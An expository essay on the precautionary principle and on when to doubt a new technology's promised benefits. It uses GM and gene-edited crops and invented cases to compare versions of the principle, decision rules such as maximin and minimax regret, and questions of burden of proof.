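# The precautionary principle and extraordinary claims: when to doubt a new technology's promised benefits

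## Two kinds of doubt about a new technology

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting on suspected harm. Under the most common one, a lack of full proof that an activity will do serious damage is no reason to delay measures against it. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is a rule about belief. The less likely a claim seems given what people already know, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. Regulators, scientists, companies and campaigners appeal to both when a new technology appears, because it comes with two sorts of claims. Developers and supporters predict a gain, such as a higher yield or cheaper electricity, before anyone has measured it in ordinary use. Critics suspect a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.

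Someone who doubts a new technology's promised benefits expects it to disappoint, while someone who doubts its safety expects it to hurt people or the environment. Public argument tends to confuse the two, so supporters hear a question about crop yields as a demand for a ban. In *Keep it complex*, an essay on expert advice, the science policy researcher Stirling (2010) called it a fallacy to treat scepticism about one particular technology as a general "anti-science" sentiment.

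### Belief, permission and reliance

These claims affect three decisions: what to believe, what to permit, and what to pay for or rely on. Philosophers already make part of this distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* separates principles for choosing an action from principles about what people should reasonably believe when the evidence is incomplete.

Someone can doubt a new technology's promised benefits and still think it safe enough to allow. Suppose a seed company announces a wheat carrying a gene from a desert grass and predicts that it will yield a fifth more grain in dry years. Anna, a farmer, has seen several supposedly drought-proof wheats come and go, and she thinks this one has a one in ten chance of delivering the extra grain. She would still let the company sell it, because feeding tests found no harm, she knows of no wild plant nearby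 that wheat crosses with, and a farmer who gets no extra grain will buy different seed next year.

Tomas, a botanist, has read the trial results and accepts the forecast in full, but he wants the ministry to refuse permission. A wild relative of wheat grows along the field margins where he works, and he fears that the gene will pass into it and create a weed that thrives in drought. The Royal Society's *GM plants* (2016), a question-and-answer guide for the public, says that crops can cross-breed with close wild relatives and that the offspring could become weedier and more invasive, whether or not the crop was genetically modified. Tomas's fear depends on the forecast being right, since a gene that didn't help the crop in a drought wouldn't help the weed either.

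If the ministry proposed to cancel an irrigation scheme because the new wheat would make it unnecessary, Anna, who favoured permission, would be appalled. Permission lets the people who want to try the wheat find out whether it works. Cancelling the scheme makes the harvest depend on the wheat working, and if it fails the country has neither the grain nor the water. Doubt about a promised benefit matters most in decisions like this one, about money, plans and which alternatives to give up.

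Doubt about a benefit can still indirectly affect whether a technology should be permitted. If Anna learned that the wheat needed an extra pesticide spray, her one-in-ten estimate would start to count against it, because there would be a definite harm and very little expected gain to offset it. A regulator needs some estimate of the gain to weigh it against the harm. Where no plausible harm exists, though, doubt about the gain gives little reason for a ban, and buyers can look after themselves.

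Approval procedures for genetically modified crops mostly address doubts about harm. The details differ between countries, but as the Royal Society explains in *GM plants*, all of them aim to establish that a new crop is safe for human or animal health and for the environment. Approval is therefore not evidence that the crop will yield what its developer predicted. Countries can also agree about a plant's biology and still disagree about whether to permit it. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* describes identical genetic edits that trigger years of environmental assessment under some countries' laws but not others', and attributes the difference to how societies define acceptable risk, not to the science. That explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. When the Royal Society's *Enabling genetic technologies for food security* (2023)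 called the idea of intrinsic risks in genetic modification "scientifically unjustified", it disagreed with European lawmakers about facts as well as values.

### Defaults, base rates and prior probabilities

A host who hasn't heard from an invited guest still has to decide how much food to buy. What she assumes until he answers is her default. If one in five guests who didn't reply came to her past dinners, the base rate is 20 percent. With no other information, she would do well to use that as her prior probability, the chance she gives to his coming before any new evidence. A message from him asking where to park would raise her estimate.

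A host may believe that a guest is staying at home and still set a place for him, because an extra place takes little effort and leaving a guest without a seat would be embarrassing. It is consistent to assume by default that something is false and still act by default as if it were true.

Anna's one in ten for the invented wheat could come from a count of earlier varieties. Of twenty that companies sold as drought-proof, two beat the older ones in ordinary fields. The company would object to this count. It might say that most of the twenty came from conventional crossing, and that both successes were among the four that carried a single well-understood gene, which gives 50 percent instead of 10. Both figures are base rates, and arithmetic alone cannot show which one to use. The company's group resembles the new wheat more closely, but four cases are very few, and a seller has an interest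 in choosing the group that favors its product. Much of the disagreement over whether a promise deserves doubt is about which past cases count as similar.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In ordinary speech, "risk" covers any chance of something bad, but decision theorists use it more narrowly. In the usual terms, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people face risk when they know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them. They face uncertainty when they know the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. They face ignorance when they don't know all the possible outcomes. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, arguing that a measurable uncertainty is so different from an unmeasurable one that it is hardly an uncertainty at all.

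Hail is a risk for a wheat farmer, because insurers have long records of how often it flattens a field. Whether the drought gene will establish itself in a wild grass is an uncertainty, because people can describe both outcomes but have no records from which to calculate the odds. The standard examples of ignorance come from hindsight. Stirling cites the halogenated hydrocarbons, industrial chemicals that seemed inert and benign until scientists belatedly recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. Early assessments left this outcome out entirely, rather than giving it too low a probability.

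The kind of doubt determines which tools are useful. If Anna's one in ten were a measured frequency, and the new wheat otherwise did no worse than the old, the average gain in a dry year would be a tenth of 20 percent, or 2 percent, and she could weigh that against the higher price of the seed. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the probability, so anyone who does the same calculation has to supply it by judgement. A precise-looking figure does not show which kind of doubt one faces. Stirling gathered 63 studies that priced the health and environmental damage from different energy technologies. Many gave tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

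Under ignorance, no calculation is possible. Stirling suggests that people can instead ask how reversible a choice's effects are and how easily industries and institutions could change direction later. He also names another condition, ambiguity, in which experts disagree about which question to ask: whether a crop is safe, whether it is the safest option, or whether it is worse than what farmers grow now.

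An obvious weakness of appeals to ignorance is that they apply to everything. The Royal Society's experts accept in *GM plants* that genetically modified crops could have unexpected side effects, but add that any new variety could too, since plants gain, lose and rearrange genes without human help. Unknown outcomes may also be good. Ignorance counts against a particular technology only if less is known about it than about others, or if its possible damage is harder to undo.

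The case for caution can also weaken as experience accumulates. In a 2023 briefing, the Royal Society judged that caution was reasonable in the early days of genetically modified crops, when people knew little about them, and that some thirty years of commercial growing now justify a fresh look at the rules. European legislators have the same experience to draw on but have kept the older requirements for crops with genes from unrelated species, reasoning that such plants might carry risks specific to the added gene.

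### Genetically modified and gene-edited crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop has received new genetic material by laboratory methods, often a gene from another species. The usual carrier is *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that naturally inserts some of its own DNA into plants. Scientists add the gene they want to the bacterium, let it infect plant cells, and grow whole plants from the cells that took up the gene. They can also coat tiny metal particles with DNA and fire them into plant tissue. Either way, the gene lands at a random place in the genome, the plant's complete set of DNA, so developers produce many plants and keep those in which the new gene works and no other gene is damaged. A plant cell holds about 30,000 genes, and genetic modification usually adds one to ten.

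The method used to produce a crop is a poor guide to its properties, so the Royal Society recommends judging each crop separately. In practice two traits dominate. One is herbicide tolerance, which lets crops survive weedkillers, such as glyphosate, that would normally kill them. A farmer can spray while the crop is growing and may not need to plough beforehand, which reduces soil erosion. But the farmer has to buy the matching weedkiller, and the system does not reduce agriculture's dependence on chemicals.

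The other trait is built-in insect resistance, known as Bt after *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that makes proteins that poison certain insects. Organic farmers have long used the bacterium as a spray. A Bt crop carries the bacterial gene and makes the protein in its own tissues, which kills caterpillars that feed on it. Many varieties now combine both traits, and the seed trade calls these stacked. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, herbicide-tolerant seed was planted on 17 percent of American soybean land in 1997 and 96 percent in 2025. Stacked seed was planted on 84 percent of maize land and 87 percent of cotton land in 2025.

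Gene-edited crops are newer. Scientists change the plant's own DNA at chosen places, often leaving no foreign gene behind. The best-known tool is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) report that CRISPR is nicknamed "molecular scissors" and that Doudna compares it to a surgeon's scalpel, next to which the older gene transfer looks like a blacksmith's hammer. The comparison is fair about where the change lands, but whether the edited plant does what its breeder hoped is a separate question.

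European Union law calls the methods new genomic techniques, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two of them. Targeted mutagenesis alters the DNA sequence at selected points. Cisgenesis inserts genetic material that conventional breeders could already have obtained by crossing. Category 1 plants, which could also have arisen in nature or by conventional breeding, are exempt from the law on GM crops after an official check. All others are category 2 and stay under that law with some changes. The European Commission says the new rules apply from 17 July 2028 and that gene-edited plants count as genetically modified until then. According to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), England already treats comparable plants similarly.

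Legislators made an exception for the two traits that dominate GM planting. An edited plant cannot enter category 1, however small the edit, if its breeders meant it to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide. Legislators based this exception more on how the plants are used than on how they are made. Careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds or increase spraying, whatever the breeding technique, and insecticidal plants can harm pollinators.

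### Why crops are the main test case

Few disputed technologies have as long a record as genetically modified (GM) crops. Farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of them in 1996. In 2025 they planted 216 million, a new high, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Researchers have since measured yields, pesticide use, farm incomes and effects on wildlife and health, so people can check both the early promises and the early fears against what happened.

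Supporters and critics of GM crops both use planting figures to argue their case. ISAAA's *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops* (2026), from an organisation that promotes the technology, counts 44 countries that have grown GM crops since 1996 and 29 more that import them, and presents this as demonstrating decades of safe use. Area and country counts show that farmers want the seed, which is some evidence that they benefit from it, but the counts do not measure safety. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, stresses that the 209.8 million hectares grown in 2024 made up only 4.2 percent of the world's farmland. That percentage implies a total of about 5 billion hectares, enough to include the world's pastures. The GM area is about 15 percent of the Royal Society's 2016 figure of 1.4 billion hectares of arable land.

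Inf'OGM makes a stronger point when it notes that GM planting is concentrated in a few crops. According to the Royal Society, soybean, maize, cotton and oilseed rape made up more than 99 percent of the GM area in 2015. Thirty years of evidence on weedkiller-tolerant soybeans is excellent for judging those soybeans, but a much weaker guide to a drought-proof wheat.

In June 2026 the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced easier access to plants that "give higher yields and require fewer pesticides", as though these benefits were established for the whole group. The Regulation adopted that day says only that such plants *could* deliver benefits. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reported opponents' complaint that the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

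The difference between "give" and "could" raises two questions that the crop dispute shares with many others. When is doubt about a promised benefit the reasonable default, and what does that doubt entitle anyone to withhold: belief, money, or permission?

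## The precautionary principle, its versions and the objections to them

Doubt might lead someone to withhold belief, money or permission, and the precautionary principle mostly concerns permission. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when officials preparing air-pollution law used a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a principle of taking care in advance. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015) describes how governments then put the idea into treaties. In 1987, ministers from the countries around the North Sea agreed that they might have to limit discharges of the most dangerous substances before there was clear proof of damage. In 1990 they promised to act against toxic, long-lasting substances that build up in living tissue, even where no scientific evidence proved that the discharges did harm.

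### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use gaps in the science as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. They may still decline to act because the measure would cost too much or the threatened damage is minor.

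In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote a more demanding version. They held that people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. They did not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and asked for open decisions that involve the people affected and consider every alternative, including taking no action. Myers (2002), writing for an environmental health network that campaigns for the principle, observed in *Questions For Precautionary Thinking* that people who simply "invoke" it treat it as "a kind of emergency measure" for slowing a new technology.

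The European Union wrote the principle into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 without defining it, and in 2000 the European Commission published a communication explaining how it meant to apply the principle. Under that communication, officials should start from as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and they need "reasonable grounds for concern" before they act. Any measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with measures officials have already taken elsewhere. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, review the measure as new data arrive, and be able to say who must produce the missing evidence. The EU's General Court gave the principle some force in 2018, when it upheld restrictions on several pesticides and held that authorities must put health, safety and the environment ahead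 of economic interests.

| Text | Suspected harm | State of the evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea ministers, 1987 | Damage from the most dangerous substances | No clear proof of a causal link | Governments may have to limit discharges |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Governments may not cite uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
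| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | People should take precautions; proponents bear the burden of proof |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that breach the chosen level of protection | Incomplete, but with reasonable grounds for concern | Officials may act, within the six conditions |

Critics tend to argue against the most extreme reading of the principle. Even *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023), which defends the principle, classes the Wingspread statement among the versions under which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies measures, normally bans, at any cost. But the statement doesn't specify the measures, so a warning label or a monitoring programme would satisfy it. It also asks for a study of all the alternatives,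 which a group that wanted automatic bans would be unlikely to request.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson compared many versions of the principle and found that nearly all of them contain a harm, a state of knowledge about it, and a remedy. The general form is that if there is evidence of at least strength E that an activity threatens harm of at least seriousness S, then we should take action A. Versions fill in E, S and A differently, so calling one "strong" or "weak" can be ambiguous. For example, a rule that bans an activity on slight evidence of catastrophe is neither stronger nor weaker than one that bans it on good evidence of moderate harm.

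MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, collects nine formulations that differ widely in what they require. Under a 1982 United Nations resolution, activities "shall not proceed" while people do not fully understand their possible adverse effects. Tomas, the botanist who fears that a drought gene will escape into wild grass, could stop the new wheat with that clause alone, since nobody fully understands gene flow along every field margin. Another version requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm and then asks farmers to use a feasible substitute. Under that version, Tomas would have to produce the evidence, and the ministry would look for another wheat that copes with drought.

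*Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, by the philosopher of science Daniel Steel, sets out a careful method for choosing which version to use. Steel starts from the rule that nobody may cite uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing when the environment is under serious threat. This excludes any decision procedure that stalls whenever the science is incomplete. He then treats harm, knowledge and remedy as adjustable, subject to two conditions that he together calls proportionality. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. A regulator applies the method by picking a safety target and then the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice.

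In an invented case, a health ministry wants to ban an insecticide because animal tests suggest that it damages children's nerves. The ministry relies on the version "some scientific evidence of serious harm to health is enough for a ban". But the insecticide also kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and the evidence that malaria harms children is much stronger. The same version therefore also rules out the ban, which fails the consistency requirement. Requiring stronger evidence would not help, because the evidence against the insecticide would fall below the new threshold before the evidence on malaria did. The ministry has to change the remedy, perhaps by allowing the insecticide only on the inside walls of houses and handing out bed nets. If several remedies meet the requirement, it chooses the cheapest.

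### A dying lake under two decision rules

Other philosophers have tried to turn the principle into a formula. *The Limits of Precaution* (Hansson, 1997) discusses maximin as the candidate. This rule from decision theory selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Its main rival is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an option delivers and the best that any option would have delivered in the same circumstances.

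Hansson's example is a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Biologists could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. One group thinks the iron will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover by itself, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, the results are as follows.

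| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of adding iron is −17, a dead lake and sick animals. The worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore says do nothing. For minimax regret, take each column in turn. If iron would save the lake, the best available result is −5, so doing nothing brings a regret of 7 and adding iron none. If the lake would recover anyway, adding iron brings a regret of 5, and if it would die anyway, again 5. The largest regret is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret says add it. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first entry as 5 instead of −5, which must be a slip, since the regret of 7 depends on the minus sign.)

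Both answers have defenders. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through caution. Hansson replies that taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, especially the worst. Steel concludes that the precautionary principle cannot be identical to both rules, because they contradict each other.

Neither rule uses probabilities, so neither takes account of how likely a technology's promised benefit is, in this case that the iron will save the lake. Suppose new measurements convince nearly every biologist that it won't, but one holds out and his colleagues can't quite exclude that he is right. Under maximin, the choice is still to do nothing, and under minimax regret it is still to add the iron. Only a calculation with probabilities reflects the change. Adding iron lowers the result by 5 in every case and raises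 it by 12 if it works, so it is better on average when the chance that it works exceeds 5 in 12, or about 42 percent. Someone who gives the three opinions equal chances gets an average of −9 for adding iron and −8 for doing nothing. Hansson calls the mistake of treating such guesses as knowledge the "tuxedo fallacy", after the casino player who always knows the odds.

Maximin also goes wrong when there is plenty of information. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, even when the chance of the circumstances in which the second pays 15 is 99 percent. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

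1. The decision-makers have no knowledge of the probabilities, or only very unreliable knowledge.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that nobody has to guard against fantasies.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance fits these conditions, and that people who argue over climate policy are really arguing about whether climate change meets them. Hansson's lake example does not meet them, because doing nothing guarantees only a dead lake, and people who want the lake alive care a good deal about doing better than that.

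Steel objects that the conditions make the choice too easy. Almost any sensible rule recommends a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, so agreement there doesn't help us decide what to do when the precaution is expensive or may fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner has found any core that can be extended to other cases. Its examples come from navigation, where sailors and pilots follow many separate precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

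The philosopher Lara Buchak still uses probabilities but lets cautious people give bad outcomes extra weight. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) illustrates this with a choice of career. Success as a musician is worth 10 and has a chance of 0.1, while success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a chance of 0.99. Music has the higher expected value, at 1 against 0.99. A cautious person might square the chance of success before multiplying, which puts law ahead, at 0.98 against 0.1. Under this approach a large enough gain can still outweigh a risk, whereas maximin ignores gains altogether.

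In the lake example, Buchak's method shows that caution can favour acting. Suppose the biologists establish that the lake won't die if they add iron. Then adding iron gives −5 for certain, and doing nothing is a gamble on the lake's recovering by itself. A cautious person who squares probabilities adds iron once the chance that it is needed passes about 24 percent, well below the usual 42 percent. Now suppose the biologists establish instead that the lake will not recover by itself. Doing nothing then gives −12 for certain, and adding iron is the gamble, since it may sicken the animals without saving the lake. The same person now wants a 65 percent chance that the iron works. A cautious person therefore needs less evidence of benefit when a technology insures against a bad outcome than when using it is a gamble.

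Buchak adds an ethical step for decisions that affect others. When policymakers don't know how much risk people would accept, they should assume those people would refuse any risk that some reasonable person would refuse. She concludes that governments should accept very costly limits on human activity to lower even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

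### Does the principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the principle, under which governments must regulate anything that might put health, safety or the environment at risk, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. Every course of action, including regulation, carries some such risk. If a health ministry permits an insecticide, children may be poisoned, but if it bans the insecticide, malaria may spread. This version of the principle rules out both choices, so an official who follows it has no permissible option.

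Defenders answer that almost nobody holds that rule. The economist Alan Randall points out that Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most official versions require a serious threat, and the danger on one side is often much greater. Requiring a serious threat excludes trivial cases, but it doesn't help when the precaution has serious effects of its own. Steel makes this point against several other defenders of the principle. Sandin, for instance, suggests reading each precaution in its context, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is guarding against infection and need not consider resistant bacteria. Steel finds no good reason to leave a known danger out of the decision.

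His own consistency condition does better. It stops the principle from contradicting itself by making it give no advice when the dangers on both sides are equally serious and equally well supported. Doctors often face such dangers, because some cancer treatments can themselves cause cancer, and they have to weigh one chance of death against another. The principle can't settle these cases, but it is still usable in others.

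### Peterson's incoherence argument

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson offered a proof that the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice when it is used as a decision rule, a formula that selects one action from several. *General Cautions about Precaution* (Stewart 2021) describes the result as an inconsistency between the formulations Peterson considers and other supposed norms of rationality. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves related results for two plausible formulations and traces the difficulty to trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

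Suppose a rule always prefers the option with the smaller chance of catastrophe. Most people also believe that a large enough ordinary gain can justify a tiny increase in that chance. Now suppose a policy would end malaria but raise the yearly chance of some global disaster, currently one in a billion, by one in a trillion. The rule forbids this policy while the belief supports it, so no one can consistently hold both. Stefánsson notes that people will draw different lessons from such results depending on what they already accept. Someone sure that no gain could justify any added risk of catastrophe will keep the rule.

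Only four years earlier, Peterson had co-written a defence of the principle with Sandin and others. Their paper, *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, argued that it is no vaguer than other decision principles and that people can make it precise through practice. Among the replies to Peterson's later proof, Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three of its premises. Randall objects that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least their relative likelihoods, when the principle exists for situations in which people lack these things. Randall is right about its purpose, but his reply is weaker than it looks. Decision-makers come closer to Peterson's conditions as scientists learn more about a danger, and a rule should not break down as knowledge improves.

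Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar avoid the clash by allowing trade-offs. They observe that road traffic kills people who never agreed to the danger, and that societies accept this because making traffic completely safe would cost too much. They conclude that precaution is a political requirement that holds unless it conflicts with others. A community facing famine may reasonably put producing enough food ahead of food safety, while a wealthy one may do the opposite. This makes the principle easier to accept, but it can no longer be expected to settle hard cases alone.

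### Is it empty, and has delay done more harm?

Sunstein also objects that weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio wording, are trivial because nobody demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel says the two objections together form a dilemma in which the principle is either vacuous or irrational.

People have in fact demanded certainty, or something close to it. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris started and funded The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, an apparently independent group that argued governments should not act against suspected dangers, above all passive smoking, without full scientific proof. The Rio wording directly contradicts that argument. Steel adds that his rule about rules has practical consequences, because it counts against cost-benefit analysis wherever nobody can supply the probabilities the analysis needs.

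The main evidence that governments need such a rule comes from case histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. In Bourguignon's summary, the cases include mercury, the pesticide DDT, passive smoking and lead, which companies added to petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s and which scientists have since linked to brain damage in heavily exposed children. In each case, decades passed between early warnings and an adequate response.

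Steel argues from this history that people who keep making one kind of serious mistake should look for a way to correct it. He also checks for the opposite mistake by reviewing cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. Often no government had regulated at all. Where one had, the rule was usually narrow, cheap and easy to reverse, like the warning label that American authorities required on products containing the sweetener saccharin. He thinks the imbalance arises because delaying regulation benefits an influential party with short-term profits at stake, while the harm is uncertain or falls on people who live far away or are not yet born.

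This is a good argument for pollutants, but the cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests because the agency's volumes gather warnings that turned out to be right rather than warnings that came to nothing. Steel's review of excessive precautions only partly corrects for this, since nobody can count the people who went untreated or hungry for lack of a medicine that was never developed or a crop that was never planted. Some of the dangers also came without warning. The European Environment Agency itself lists damage to the ozone layer before 1974 as a surprise. A rule that required evidence of harm would have allowed chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals responsible, although one that treated long-lasting chemicals as suspect might have stopped them.

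Other precautions look excessive and were both expensive and harmful. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar cite the 50 or so countries that banned flights from South Africa to keep out the Omicron variant of COVID-19, despite evidence that it was already circulating worldwide. Precautions in genetic engineering have varied in how easily they could be reversed. In 1974 eleven researchers asked colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). The work resumed after a conference agreed on safeguards the following February, so this precaution was brief and easy to reverse. Rules that governments later wrote for GM crops have proved much harder to revise, although the Commission's own conditions call for regular review. Steel's history shows that delaying precautions has often been the worse mistake with industrial chemicals. It gives weaker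 support for expecting the same of every new technology, especially one whose absence would itself hurt people.

### Where the promised benefit enters

The products in these histories mostly did what their makers said they would. Lead made engines run more smoothly, asbestos resisted fire, and DDT killed mosquitoes. The harm came from effects that the makers had ignored or denied. This record is a reason to take warnings seriously, but not to expect that a drought-proof wheat will fail to yield more grain. Steel's typical case also involves a short-term gain and an uncertain or distant harm, and he takes the gain for granted.

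Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar make the assumption explicit by restating the principle as an argument that anyone calling for precaution must complete. That person must show that the technology can deliver the value it exists to produce, and that current science makes it plausible that it would cause some damage. They must also show that the damage is significant, that the value does not make up for it, and that there is no morally acceptable situation in which its victims would knowingly agree to the risk. If so, society should use a safe alternative where there is one, and otherwise require measures that reduce the danger. Only if neither exists should it ban the technology, until new evidence calls for another look.

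The first premise, that the technology or policy has a benefit, is meant to block a familiar abuse of the precautionary principle. Opponents of climate policy sometimes appeal to precaution against emission cuts because the cuts may damage the economy. Under this scheme, they would first have to concede that the cuts reduce climate damage. Oddly, though, the scheme gives no reason to restrict a useless technology, however plausible the harm, because the first premise is then false. A regulator would need some other reason to refuse it, for example that a risk with no benefit isn't worth taking.

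One family of versions does come close to doubting benefits. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. Some authors read the principle as a similar rule about evidence, under which signs of serious harm count for more than signs of safety or benefit. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts beliefs. Their objection is sound for beliefs, but a regulator can act on weak evidence of harm while still thinking that the evidence is weak and the promised gain quite likely. Jonas's rule is also a poor way to tell good promises from bad ones, because it would discount well-tested and untested benefits alike.

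In the other versions, doubt about a benefit matters indirectly, most clearly through Gardiner's second condition. A country with full granaries may care little about extra grain in dry years, while farmers who have lost two harvests care a great deal. Both attitudes concern how much the gain is worth if it arrives. Anna, the farmer who gives the drought-proof wheat one chance in ten, has a further reason to treat the gain as small, because she doesn't expect to get it. She can use that estimate under Gardiner's first condition so long as the unknown probabilities are those of the harm. For example, developers may be able to judge the benefit from a long record of earlier seeds even when nobody knows how often a gene will escape into wild grass.

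Doubts about promised benefits also affect how much a precaution gives up, which Rio's "cost-effective", the Commission's benefits and costs, and Steel's efficiency all take into account. Refusing a new crop means giving up whatever it would have produced, so the less likely the gain, the smaller the expected loss. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a formula that shows this effect. It treats precaution as a choice between a familiar option and one that might bring surprises nobody has listed. The surprises get a weight between 0 and 1, according to how seriously the decision-maker takes the idea that the list is incomplete. The familiar option wins if that weight, multiplied by how much better it would do after a surprise, exceeds the new option's advantage in the listed circumstances.

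Suppose the new wheat promises an extra fifth of a harvest in a dry year, and an unlisted surprise would mean losing five harvests. If the ministry believes the promise, caution is the better choice once the surprises have a weight above 0.04. If it shares Anna's estimate, the expected gain falls to a fiftieth of a harvest and the threshold drops to 0.004. The formula assumes that surprises are mostly unpleasant, which may not be true. If the ministry gives them no weight and knows of no other harm, the wheat is the better choice even with Anna's small expected gain.

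## Burden of proof: who must show what, and how strongly

The ministry that has to decide about the drought-proof wheat can't do any such sum until somebody hands it the numbers. Campaigners usually want the company to supply them, and the Wingspread authors wrote that demand into their version of the precautionary principle. Companies often answer that nobody can prove a negative. The quarrel lasts partly because "burden of proof" covers four separate matters:

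1. who must supply the evidence
2. what it must show: that the technology is safe, or that it delivers the promised benefit
3. how strong it must be
4. what people may do until it arrives.

A French dispute shows how much the last two matter. In 2003, as van den Belt recounts in *Biotechnology, the US-EU dispute and the Precautionary Principle*, the campaign group Attac demanded a ban on open-air trials of GM crops. It wanted precaution to apply until scientists could demonstrate "a total absence of risk". Nobody can meet that standard, and the ban would have stopped researchers from getting any closer to it. The heads of INRA, the public agricultural research institute, had already argued that France needed field trials to learn how far added genes spread.

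INRA's critics reasonably replied that researchers could measure how far pollen travels just as well with ordinary crops, and that commercial fields in North America had already shown that added genes reach other plants. That answers the question of distance, but Tomas, the botanist, still wouldn't know whether a drought gene would help the wild grass that received it.

Van den Belt concludes that shifting the burden to a technology's proponents makes sense only if someone also specifies the standard of proof. If the wheat company bears the burden but has to show only that safety is plausible, a few feeding tests would be enough, and nearly every crop would pass. If the critics bear it but need only a reasonable suspicion of harm, Tomas could stop the wheat with a paragraph about field margins. The burden of proof decides the outcome only when the evidence falls short of the standard, so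 a rule that assigns the burden without setting the standard settles very little.

Holdway, in *Reducing Uncertainty*, lists possible standards of proof, from "reasonable grounds for concern" at the low end to the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". Most treaties and declarations on precaution don't specify which one applies.

### What to assume in the meantime

Courts have long used presumptions to act before the evidence is in. If someone has been missing for seven years without explanation, many courts proceed as though the person were dead, so that the family can settle the estate. If the person returns, the presumption lapses. In *On Presumption* (1983), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave such rules a general form: given that one thing is the case, proceed as if another were true until there is sufficient reason to believe that it isn't. A presumption guides action without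 requiring belief, so a judge can presume a defendant innocent while privately thinking him guilty.

Ullmann-Margalit distinguished several grounds for choosing one presumption over its opposite. The presumption may be more likely to be true, as with the missing person. Wrongly presuming the opposite may do more harm, which is the usual defence of presuming innocence. Or the presumption may be a more convenient way to reach a decision. Disputes about new technologies mix these grounds. When a seed company asks people to presume its wheat is safe because earlier GM crops were, it appeals to likelihood, and critics can attack the comparison. A campaigner who wants to presume danger because a weed can't be recalled appeals to the harm a mistake could do. Showing that the weed is improbable weakens that argument without refuting it.

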